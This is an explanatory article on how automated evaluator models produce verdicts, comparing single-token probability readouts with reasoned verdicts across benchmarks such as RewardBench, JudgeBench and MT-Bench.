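# Single-token and reasoned verdicts in automated evaluator models

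## How a verdict is taken from an evaluator model

An evaluator model, or judge, is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and because many chatbot requests have no single correct answer that a simple program could check. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. Besides ranking chatbots, judges now supply the reward signal for training new models and pick the best of several candidate answers to a question.

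There are two ways to get a verdict from an evaluator model. One is to let the model write, usually some reasoning and then a verdict, and take the verdict from the text. The other is to read the probabilities it gives to the possible verdicts at the point where its answer would begin. A written verdict can come with reasons that a person can check, but the model has to generate every word of them. Reading the probabilities takes only a single pass through the model, and they indicate a degree of confidence but give no reasons.

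### One response or two

In pointwise judging, the prompt contains one response, and the evaluator model scores it, say from 1 to 5. In pairwise judging, the prompt contains two responses to the same question, and the model picks the better one. Zheng and colleagues describe drawbacks of both methods. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses, so ten responses make 45 pairs but need only ten pointwise scores. Pointwise scores may miss a small difference between two good responses, and they tend to shift when the evaluator model is replaced with another.

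In pairwise judging, judges often favour whichever response comes first (or, less often, second), so swapping the order can change which response is preferred. This change is called a position flip. As a cautious remedy, Zheng and colleagues run every pair in both orders and count a win only if the same response wins twice, with a tie otherwise. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) also runs both orders but averages the outputs, which keeps some information from pairs where the two runs disagree.

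### From logits to a verdict

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any prompt it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary: the higher the logit, the likelier that token is to come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of these values over the vocabulary, as in the formula that *JET* (2026) uses to score candidate answers:

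p(token) = exp(z of that token) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens in the vocabulary

The resulting probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. To write text, the model either takes the most likely token each time (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It then adds the token to the prompt and repeats the process. Writing a page of reasoning takes several hundred repetitions.

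Now suppose that a pairwise prompt ends by asking for A or B. These are the verdict tokens, the tokens that state the decision. An evaluator who wants to know how the model leans can take their two logits, zA and zB, and apply the softmax to them alone:

p(A) = exp(zA) / (exp(zA) + exp(zB))

With logits of 2.0 for A and 1.2 for B, exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(1.2) about 3.32, so p(A) = 7.39 / 10.71 = 0.69. The probability depends only on the gap between the logits, so logits of 12.0 and 11.2 would also give 0.69, while a gap of 3 would give 0.95. A greedy written verdict would be "A" in all of these cases. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) therefore describes the written verdict as a one-bit version of the probability. Its formula has the same form, with YES and NO as labels, but first adds up the probabilities of all tokens that count as YES and, separately, all that count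 as NO.

The two-label formula leaves the rest of the vocabulary out of the denominator, so it returns 0.69 even if the model would most likely have started with another word.

For scores, the same operation over the digits 1 to 5 gives a judgment distribution, that is, a probability for each permitted score. The evaluator can report the most likely score, which is what greedy decoding returns, or the expected score:

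expected score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

Take two responses to the same question, each scored on its own.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 3 | 3.15 |
| Second response | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 3 | 3.43 |

The mean score is 0.05 + 0.30 + 1.35 + 1.20 + 0.25 = 3.15 for the first response and 0.02 + 0.16 + 1.50 + 1.00 + 0.75 = 3.43 for the second. The most likely score for both is 3, so a judge that outputs only that digit rates them equally. The mean is higher for the second response because its probability of a 5 is three times as large.

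Breaking such ties with the mean does not always give the right verdict. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a case in which an evaluator judged a correct and an incorrect attempt at one task 100 times. The expected score on a 5-point scale left no ties and put the correct attempt ahead in 69 runs. On a 20-point scale, it put the correct attempt ahead in 77. These results are better than leaving the tied runs undecided, but the verdict was still wrong about a quarter of the time.

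Real distributions are often much more lopsided than the ones in the table. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) gives an example in which ChatGPT scored a piece of research on a four-level scale. OpenAI's interface returned natural log probabilities of −0.003 for the token "3", −5.75 for "2" and −9.88 for "4". Raising *e* to these powers gives probabilities of 0.997, 0.003 and 0.00005, so the expected score is 2.997, which for most purposes is 3. The interface returned five tokens in all, including the word "three", so whoever calculates the expected score has to decide which tokens count towards each score level.

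Some interfaces don't return probabilities. An evaluator can then sample the judge many times and average the scores, as *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) did with about 100 outputs per item. Its prompt also asked for a justification before the score, so the average covers about 100 different justifications. This makes it slightly different from a direct read of the probabilities at one position in one text.

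### Five procedures under two names

Papers tend to sort judges into those that reason and those that do not. At least five procedures hide behind that division.

1. A forced read of the logits. The evaluator runs the prompt through the model once and compares only the permitted verdict tokens, whatever the model would have written if left alone. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, find this operation in benchmark software that scores the candidate answers only against each other, and in constrained decoding, which blocks every token except the legal ones. They also note that AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic ranking of chatbots, computes its main win rate from the probabilities of a single output token.

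2. A short generated answer. The prompt asks for a preference without an explanation, the model writes freely, and a program searches the text for the verdict. The "Vanilla" prompt in Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, works this way.

3. A brief explanation before the verdict. Zeng and colleagues ask for "concise reasoning" first, and Wang and colleagues for a "short explanation". The model is an ordinary chat model, and the reasoning comes from the prompt.

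4. Long reasoning by a model trained to reason. Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. This lets researchers compare a model with itself, as Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Reasoning Is Not Free*. The latter point out that such models usually learn to reason on problems with checkable answers, with no explicit training in judging, so it is an open question how much of the skill carries over.

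5. Reasoning followed by a read of the verdict token's probabilities. The model writes its reasoning chain, and the evaluator then takes the distribution at the verdict position instead of just the token that appears there. An early relative is Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, who trained models to check solutions by ordinary next-token prediction, let them reason first, and took a majority vote over several chains.

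The last procedure needs a rule for finding the verdict position in a long text. When the judge follows the answer format, Wang and colleagues use the format to find the position. Otherwise, they take the last position where the verdict tokens together have more than half of the probability. If there is no such position, they record the lowest score or a tie. The probabilities at the verdict position also depend on the preceding reasoning, and they usually concentrate on one verdict because that verdict is already clear from the reasoning.

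"No reasoning" in a paper may therefore mean a forced read or a short generated answer. Wang and colleagues concluded that reasoning often harms a judge, and Jayarao and colleagues that it clearly helps, but they tested largely different things. Wang and colleagues used a forced read, at least on their open-weight models, starting the model's reply with a fixed prefix such as "Rating A:" and taking the single token that followed. They compared this with a brief explanation. Jayarao and colleagues sampled text with the thinking mode off and compared it with long reasoning.

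A model may still reason when its thinking mode is switched off. Villuri and colleagues switched it off and asked for exactly one character, but they allowed up to 500 tokens, and some of their judges worked through the question anyway. Conversely, G-Eval, the 2023 method that made expected scores popular, is often described as using chain-of-thought prompting, but according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model first writes a list of evaluation steps for the task in general. The probabilities of the scores 1 to 5 are then read with no reasoning about the particular response.

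### Measures of a judge

Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge's preference matches the correct label. Papers differ in how they score ties. Wang and colleagues give them half a point, so many ties pull a method's accuracy towards 50%.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the judge's probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.69, the squared difference for that item is (1 − 0.69)² = 0.10 if A is better and 0.69² = 0.48 if B is better. Lower scores are better, and a judge that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

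Expected calibration error is computed by grouping judgments by stated confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. If a judge is right on 70% of the items where its stated confidence is 90%, the gap for that group is 0.2.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn correct item gets a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the score ranks items no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge can have an excellent AUROC and still be badly overconfident throughout.

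### Four benchmarks

Most experiments on readouts use one or more of four public test sets, which differ mainly in what makes one response better than the other.

MT-Bench judges an evaluator's verdicts against human preference. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories from writing and roleplay to mathematics and coding, and collected about 3,000 expert votes on different models' answers. Because people disagree about these answers, a perfect score is neither attainable nor especially meaningful.

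Zeng and colleagues built the LLMBar benchmark to have labels that depend less on taste. In each of its 419 pairs, one response follows the instruction and the other departs from it, and expert annotators agreed on 94% of the labels. A hundred pairs come from existing preference data. The other 319 are adversarial, meaning that the wrong response tends to look better than the right one. In one adversarial set, a weak model answers the actual instruction, while the competing response is a stronger answer to a similar but different instruction.

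*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) is larger and more mixed. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response: 358 of ordinary chat, 456 of difficult chat, 740 on safety and 1,431 on reasoning. Most of the reasoning items pair correct code with buggy code. The benchmark was built to test reward models, which are trained on preference data to output a single number for a response, but it can also test judges. Its difficult chat section includes all 419 LLMBar pairs and some MT-Bench items, so agreement between results on these benchmarks is weaker confirmation than it looks.

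Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* to test whether a judge can recognise a correct answer to a hard question. They had one model answer each question several times, checked the answers automatically, and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each pair contains a correct and an incorrect response from the same model, in much the same style. GPT-4o supplied 350 pairs (154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet another 270.

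Tan and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as wrong. Under this rule, a judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders on only a quarter of the pairs, although they treat 50% as random guessing. GPT-4o's score of 51% when asked for a bare verdict is therefore somewhat better than chance, though it is often read as chance performance.

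*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both score about 96% on JudgeBench, with ties left out, and 94 to 96% on RewardBench. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, both models reach 85%. Research on readouts mostly omits judges this strong because, as Villuri and colleagues note, frontier models behind a commercial interface do not expose their logits. GPT-4o, which Wang and colleagues could read, is a partial exception. The usual subjects are open-weight models of 12 billion parameters or fewer, such as Llama-3.1-8B. That model scored 41% on JudgeBench when Tan and colleagues tested it, and studies from 2026 still use it as a judge.

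## The case for reading the verdict's probabilities

A judge's greedy verdict can be worked out from its probabilities, but not the other way around. For a given prompt, an evaluator who reads the probabilities can therefore do at least as well as one who reads only the verdict, provided they know how to use the extra information.

Some researchers go further and argue that a judge does better without writing an explanation before its verdict, because the explanation removes the gradations in its probabilities. This is a separate claim that needs empirical evidence, since the probabilities after an explanation could be better or worse than the ones the judge would have given straight away.

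### Weighted scores in G-Eval

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) asked OpenAI's models to rate news summaries and chatbot replies. The prompt ended with a form that had room only for a score. On some tasks the models gave nearly every text the same score, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, and scores that hardly vary can't correlate well with human ratings. The models also gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many texts tied. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, solved both problems because a summary could now get a score like 2.59.

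Liu and colleagues tested the method on SummEval, a collection of news summaries that people had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They measured the judge's agreement with the human raters by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both put the summaries in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the average correlation was 0.346 for plain scores and 0.401 for weighted ones. With GPT-4, the gain was much smaller, from 0.502 to 0.514.

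The GPT-4 result is a weak test of reading probabilities, because GPT-4 didn't return any at the time. Liu and colleagues instead estimated them coarsely, from the frequencies of 20 sampled answers per summary. If the model gives a summary a 3 with probability 0.8 and a 4 with probability 0.2, the expected score is 3.2, but the average of 20 samples has a standard error of about 0.09. Two summaries whose expected scores differ by 0.1 will therefore often tie or be ranked in the wrong order. This noise may have hidden part of the gain, or GPT-4 may have had less to gain.

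GPT-4 did better with plain scores (0.446) than with weighted ones (0.418) on Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties and consider the comparison unfair. Tau counts the pairs of summaries that the judge orders as the human raters do and subtracts the pairs it orders the opposite way. Common versions then divide by a number that shrinks when there are ties, so a judge that gives equal scores to every close pair loses little. The objection is reasonable, but the lower tau still suggests that the orderings added by the weighted scores were less reliable than the ones the plain scores already gave.

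### Win rates from a single token

AlpacaEval brought the same idea to pairwise judging. It compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, and the chatbot's win rate is its position on the leaderboard. In the original version of 2023, GPT-4 put the two answers in order of preference and each comparison counted as a win or a loss. For version 2.0, released in January 2024, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaEval*, switched to GPT-4 Turbo, had it output a single token, and used the log probabilities to get a graded preference:

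win rate = 100 × average over all instructions of p(chatbot's answer is preferred)

The two ways of counting can differ a lot. If the probabilities on five instructions are 0.95, 0.60, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, the chatbot wins four comparisons out of five, or 80%. The average probability is only 55%, because three of the four wins were narrow. The lower figure is the better estimate if the judge is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives 0.55 win about 55% of the time with human raters.

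Li and colleagues found that single-token verdicts made judging cheaper and faster. To their surprise, the single token and the graded preference also reduced the judge's bias towards long answers.

Much of that bias remained. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared the baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, with itself under different instructions. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible. The probabilities reflected the judge's preferences in fine detail, including its preference for length.

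Dubois and colleagues corrected for this with a logistic regression, which predicts the probability that the judge prefers an answer based on which chatbot wrote it, how much longer it is than the baseline's answer, and how difficult the instruction is. They then set the length difference to zero to estimate the win rate for answers of equal length. With this correction, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% and 51.6%. The leaderboard's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from anonymous chatbots, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

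So a judge that outputs one token can rank whole chatbots almost exactly as a crowd of users does. But the ranking averages over 805 instructions, which removes a lot of random error, so a judge could produce this ranking and still be unreliable on any single pair.

### Use in current research

Researchers now use probability-weighted scores in work that has little to do with judges. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studies models that start to behave badly in general after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. It measures this behaviour by having GPT-4o rate each response from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence, and uses the expected scores in its analysis.

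Graded scores are even more useful for ranking a long list. *ReGround* (2026) looks for the passages of a scientific paper that help answer a reviewer's comment. The judge answers A or B for each paragraph, section or caption, and the program sorts them by the probability of A. Written verdicts alone would split a 60-paragraph paper into two groups, with no ranking within either.

This loss of order lowers a judge's AUROC. Suppose a judge says YES to 80% of correct solutions and to 30% of incorrect ones. If we draw one solution of each kind, the correct one gets the only YES in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of draws. In another 38%, both get the same verdict, and each tie counts as half a correct ordering. The AUROC of the written verdict is therefore 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75. If the probabilities order two thirds of the tied pairs correctly, it rises to 0.81. Gulati and Wunder thought ties put the written verdict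 at such a disadvantage that they left it out of their main results and used the probability of YES as the standard for other methods to beat.

In practice, the probabilities are not always available. When *MORABLES* (2025) tested moral reasoning with multiple-choice questions about fables, OpenAI's interface returned the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, but nothing comparable was available for Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 or the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) was able to get the top 20 for Gemini 2.5 Flash through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, and assigned a probability of 0.00001 to any rating from 1 to 5 that was missing from the list.

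Twenty tokens are usually enough to cover five ratings, but a scale from 0 to 100 has 101 permitted scores. The evaluator then has to divide the probability-weighted sum of the returned scores by their total probability. Otherwise the missing probability counts as a score of zero. For example, if the returned scores average 80 and hold 95% of the probability, the undivided sum is 76.

*MORABLES* also compared scoring GPT-4o on the token it wrote with scoring it on the option that had the highest probability. The accuracies were statistically indistinguishable, as expected, since the written option is nearly always the most likely one. The probabilities can therefore help an evaluator only if it does more than pick the highest.

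### The mean against the mode

Wang and colleagues tested this most thoroughly, in work they posted in March 2025 and published that November. Their four judges were GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, an open-weight model trained specifically for evaluation. On RewardBench and MT-Bench, the judges scored responses on a 9-point scale and compared them in pairs and in longer lists. For each setting, Wang and colleagues checked whether the mean of the judgment distribution (the expected score) picked the right response more often than the mode (the most likely score).

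The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. If the two were equally good, it would have been more accurate in about 60. The cases draw on the same four judges and two benchmarks, so they amount to far fewer than 120 independent tests. But the advantage appeared in pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging.

Ties explain much of the mode's poor performance in pointwise judging. Each tie counts as half right, so the mode scores 50% on tied pairs, and the mean does better on those pairs if its accuracy is above 50%.

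Suppose a judge's most likely scores tie on 30% of pairs and are right on 80% of the others. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%. If its mean scores give the same verdicts on the untied pairs and are right on 60% of the tied ones, accuracy rises to 74%. The gain comes entirely from these close pairs, and the judge is still wrong on 40% of them.

The mean can also overrule the mode where there is no tie, and it isn't necessarily the best way to summarise a distribution. Wang and colleagues tried several alternatives and found that risk-averse ones, which penalise a response for the chance that it is bad, often improved accuracy. A simple rule of this kind subtracts the typical shortfall below the mean, calculated as the square root of the average squared shortfall. Here are two invented responses on a 5-point scale:

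| | Probabilities | Most likely score | Mean | Mean minus shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response X | 4 for certain | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Response Y | 0.50 on 5, 0.25 on 4, 0.25 on 2 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Y ranks higher by the mode, X and Y tie on the mean, and X ranks higher under the risk-averse rule. Y's squared shortfall is 4 with probability 0.25 and zero otherwise, so its mean is 1, as is the square root of that mean. A written verdict would not show that the judge gave Y a one-in-four chance of being poor. Such caution may help on RewardBench because many of its rejected responses look fine apart from one error, such as a bug in a program, and some probability on a low score could be a sign that the judge has partly detected the error.

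The spread of a judge's probabilities can also be informative when there is no right answer. Human raters often disagree, and *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) argues that replacing their opinions with a single verdict loses information. If seven raters in ten prefer response A, a verdict of "A" leaves out the other three. A judge's probabilities could in principle represent this split. However, the paper's method trains the judge to match the distribution of human ratings, and the probabilities of a judge without this training could look quite different. They may be spread out because the model is confused by the question rather than because people would disagree about it.

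### Scores with and without an explanation

When Wang and colleagues had responses scored individually and used the mean, leaving out the short explanation before the verdict raised accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. Llama-3.1-8B improved under both rules:

| Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy | With explanation | Without explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 72.7% | 79.3% | 6.6 points |
| Mode | 69.6% | 72.2% | 2.6 points |

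They attribute the pattern to reasoning putting nearly all of the probability on one score, which brings the mean close to the mode and makes ties return. The Llama figures fit this account, since the mean's lead over the mode shrinks from 7.1 points without reasoning to 3.1 with it.

The mode also improved without the explanation. Because the mode depends only on which score is most probable, lost spread can't fully account for the improvement. The explanation must also have changed the most probable score, on balance for the worse. A model of this size may well write a plausible but mistaken remark about a response and then score the response to match.

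*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found something similar with a larger model. Its judge, OLMo2-32B, scored hundreds of thousands of short texts from 0 to 2, using instructions adapted from an earlier research group's, which had the model explain its score before giving it. Asking for the score first brought the judge closer to human annotators and made the explanation unnecessary, so each judgment took about 10 tokens instead of 150. The judge wrote its scores directly, so the improvement did not come from averaging over probabilities. The result supports the simpler idea that a short explanation can make a judge's scores worse.

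Results for a stronger judge are more neutral. Li and colleagues measured how often judges agreed with the majority of human annotators on about 650 instructions from AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo agreed 68.1% of the time when it ranked the two answers directly and 68.6% when it wrote a concise explanation first, a difference too small to be meaningful for a set this size. (A single human annotator agreed with the majority of the others 65.7% of the time.) Both versions gave only a win or loss, so the comparison can't show how the explanation affected the probabilities, but there is no sign that it made GPT-4 Turbo a worse judge.

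### Where leaving out the explanation hurts

Wang and colleagues found that the explanation usually helped in pairwise ranking, the opposite of their result for individual scores. One likely reason is that a pairwise judge can compare the two responses directly, so it needs fine gradations less and loses less when the distribution is collapsed. Writing may also help it more, since comparing two long texts involves finding the points on which they differ, and these are easier to weigh once they are written down.

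Prometheus-2-7B lost the most accuracy, falling from 75.4% on MT-Bench with an explanation to 33.4% without one. A 42-point drop suggests that the readout itself failed, probably because the model was trained to write feedback before its verdict and rarely had to give the verdict immediately. The probabilities of the verdict tokens still add up to 1 after the softmax, so an evaluator who looked only at them would not notice the problem. Checking a sample of verdicts against human labels would reveal it quickly.

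The mean keeps its advantage over the mode whether or not the prompt asks for an explanation. The case against explanations is narrower because it rests mainly on individual scores from four judges released in 2023 and 2024, three of which have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. None of them had learned to reason at length before answering, and their explanations were short. A few sentences of commentary from Llama-3.1-8B are weak evidence of what happens when a model works through a proof or traces a program line by line before giving a score.

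## The case for letting the judge reason first

A language model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, a few dozen in the small models that researchers usually test as judges. Each layer can process many parts of the text at once, but when each step of a calculation needs the previous result, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can complete. Suppose a judge must decide whether a program prints the right number after a loop that changes a variable 200 times. If it answers immediately, it has the same few dozen layers for this loop as for one that runs twice, so it has to guess unless there is a shortcut. If it writes down the value after each round, it can start the next round from that value and take as many steps as the program does.

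Reading the probabilities doesn't get around this limit. They indicate how strongly the judge leans towards A before it has done the work, so they measure its guess more precisely without making it more reliable. The same problem arises with a proof that has a long chain of algebra, where a wrong line may look much like a right one until someone works it out.

Many checks are shorter, but the judge has to actually do them. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two models tried to solve x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0 and answered x = 2 and x = 0. Substituting 2 gives 8 − 16 + 12 − 24 = −20, and substituting 0 gives −24, so both are wrong (the solution is 4). A language model that rated how much reasoning this comparison needs gave it 3 out of 10 and explained that x = 2 was correct. It mentioned substitution but didn't carry it out, and a judge would gain nothing from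 writing such an explanation before its verdict.

### Qwen3 with thinking on and off

Jayarao and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models the same prompts with thinking mode off and on, presenting every RewardBench pair in both orders. Both modes produced sampled text, so the baseline without thinking is not a forced single-token read. The table gives percentage accuracy without thinking, then with it.

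| RewardBench category | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0 → 83.0 | 86.5 → 93.0 | 95.1 → 96.1 |
| Difficult chat | 44.5 → 46.6 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 → 48.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 84.2 → 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 51.5 → 70.3 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 77.1 → 96.1 |
| Mean of the four | 51.9 → 62.0 | 67.6 → 77.9 | 79.1 → 89.7 |

The mean gain is about 10 points at every model size. All three models gain 19 to 21 points on the reasoning items, which are mostly code. If the argument about layers is right, the effect should be largest on these items. They make up nearly half of RewardBench, so the 4B model gains about 13 points when every item counts equally.

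In the other categories, the gain from reasoning depends on the model as much as on the task. On ordinary chat, the 4B model gains little, but the 0.6B model gains 19 points. On difficult chat, the 4B model gains 19 points, while the 0.6B model stays below 50%, which is worse than chance. Reasoning seems to help when a model's immediate verdict is often wrong but the check is still within its ability.

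Reasoning first also rarely turns a correct verdict into a wrong one. The 4B model judged 16.6% of the reasoning items correctly only with thinking, and 1.7% correctly only without it. For difficult chat, the figures are 22.5% and 4.0%. On a multilingual version of the benchmark, thinking raised the model's average accuracy from 75.6% to 84.5%, with a gain in each of the 23 language versions.

Jayarao and colleagues also tried to help the non-thinking judges in other ways. For the 4B model, the mean gains were:

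| Help given to the 4B judge | Mean gain in points |
|---|---|
| Majority of three sampled verdicts | 0.9 |
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 4.5 |
| A rubric (a list of criteria) | 4.9 |
| A reference answer by Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 6.2 |
| Thinking mode | 10.5 |

Voting removes some of the sampling randomness, so its small effect suggests that randomness in the baseline explains little of the gap. The non-thinking judge tends to make the same mistake each time. The reference answer helps more, but it comes from a much stronger model, and the judge still reaches only 85.7% on the reasoning items with it, compared with 96.1% with thinking.

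Safety is the exception. The 4B model scored 95.3% on these items with a rubric and 87.7% with thinking. The 1.7B model also did better with a rubric, but the 0.6B model did worse. Jayarao and colleagues' explanation is that safety depends on policy, which a rubric states explicitly. This makes sense, since a judge can't work out by reasoning alone which refusals a benchmark's designers wanted. But the researchers used a separate rubric for each part of the benchmark, and the one for dangerous requests states at the start that refusing is the correct behaviour. That gives away much of the answer, so a general safety rubric would probably help less.

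### Ten tokens or 8,192

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested 16 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on a different task. Two models, one strong and one weaker, attempted about 32,000 problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The judge received the problem, the correct answer and the attempted solution, and had to label the solution correct or incorrect. For a quick verdict, it had to answer in one word, with a limit of 10 tokens. For a reasoned verdict, it wrote an explanation first, with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

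Laddha and colleagues obtained the quick verdict by generating text with greedy decoding and using a program to search it for the word "correct" or "incorrect". They did not read the logits, so their results concern short answers and are only indirect evidence about probabilities.

The table below lists six of the thirteen judges that ran in both modes, with accuracy in per cent for the quick verdict followed by the reasoned one. The three subject columns are simple averages over the datasets in each subject.

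| Judge | Mathematics | Science | General reasoning | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0 → 67.0 | 46.9 → 79.1 | 47.2 → 63.3 | 43.2 → 65.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.6 → 94.1 | 83.5 → 87.9 | 74.8 → 86.5 | 87.6 → 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.9 → 94.4 | 60.4 → 85.4 | 58.7 → 80.5 | 77.5 → 86.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 → 92.0 | 86.1 → 84.8 | 83.4 → 75.5 | 86.8 → 83.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.4 → 93.8 | 87.9 → 87.6 | 85.8 → 86.8 | 89.5 → 87.9 |
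| Phi-4 (14B) | 95.9 → 93.3 | 88.1 → 88.1 | 86.5 → 85.8 | 89.6 → 87.2 |

Quick verdicts did better on mathematics for 8 of the 13 judges, and reasoned verdicts did better on general reasoning for 8 of the 13. The mathematics result is consistent with the argument that checking takes steps, because the judges were given the correct answer and told to compare final answers and ignore the working. Deciding whether a solution that ends in 16 matches an answer of 16 takes no mathematics, so reasoning could add little.

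Reasoning first could still make a judge worse. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 96.0% to 85.5% on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school mathematics problems. According to Laddha and colleagues, its errors were concentrated on solutions with plausible steps and a wrong final answer, where the judge followed the steps and accepted the answer despite instructions to ignore the steps.

Laddha and colleagues conclude that whether reasoning helps depends on the structure of the task, not the capability of the model, but in their results both seem to matter. On mathematics, all seven judges with 3.8 billion parameters or more scored 0.5 to 2.6 points lower with reasoning, while five of the six smaller ones scored higher, often by more than 10 points. Very small models apparently need to write out some reasoning even to compare two answers.

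The gains on general reasoning are also hard to interpret. Qwen3-4B's score on WinoGrande, a test that asks what a pronoun refers to, rose from 71% to 95% with reasoning, and Laddha and colleagues credit step-by-step analysis of the sentence. But the judge already had the correct option, so reasoning may have mainly helped it work out which option the solution had chosen. Larger judges such as Qwen3-8B scored 94% with or without reasoning.

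### Training a judge to reason

Instead of just asking for reasoning in the prompt, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to reason about judging, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and a reward makes the successful attempts more likely. The judge writes its reasoning, then scores two responses from 1 to 10. A fixed rule compares these scores with those in the training data, which came from GPT-4:

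| Part of the reward | Points |
|---|---|
| Format | +1 if the reasoning and scores are in the right places, down to −1 for severe errors |
| Order | +2 if the judge's preference (or tie) matches GPT-4's, otherwise −1.5 |
| Closeness | +1 if both scores match exactly, or +0.6 if the order is right and they are off by at most 2 in total |
| Margin | +0.2 if the order is right and the gap is at least as wide as GPT-4's |

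If GPT-4 gave 8 and 5, a judge that answers 9 and 5 in the right format earns 1 + 2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.8 points. One that answers 6 and 7 gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each reward with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The training rule makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. It doesn't assess the content of the reasoning, so the judge learns to write whatever text tends to come before good scores.

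Chen and colleagues tested the judges on PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 human-labeled comparisons. The 7B model agreed with the human labels 64.0% of the time before training and 78.3% after, close to the 78.7% scored by DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example judgments, raised the same 7B model's agreement to only 73.6%.

The 4.7-point difference between the two methods is not purely an effect of reasoning, because the fine-tuned judge scores first and explains afterwards. In an example from Chen and colleagues, both judges compared two sets of study notes on American history, one vague and repetitive, the other a list of dated events. The fine-tuned judge wrote "5,5" and then a short comment. The trained reasoner pointed out the repetition and a wrong founding date and gave scores of 2 and 9. Fine-tuning a judge to explain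 first, or using reinforcement learning without any reasoning, might have closed part of the gap.

Some evidence suggests that the reasoning itself contributed. Chen and colleagues divided the test into five categories and had each item rated for how much reasoning it needed. The reasoning judge's advantage over the fine-tuned judge, measured by F1 score (which balances missed cases against false ones), rose from zero in the category that needed the least reasoning to 4.5 points in the one that needed the most. However, this trend rests on only five data points, and the ratings came from the same procedure that had accepted x = 2. A small bonus for longer reasoning left agreement unchanged and lowered the F1 score, so length alone didn't produce the gain.

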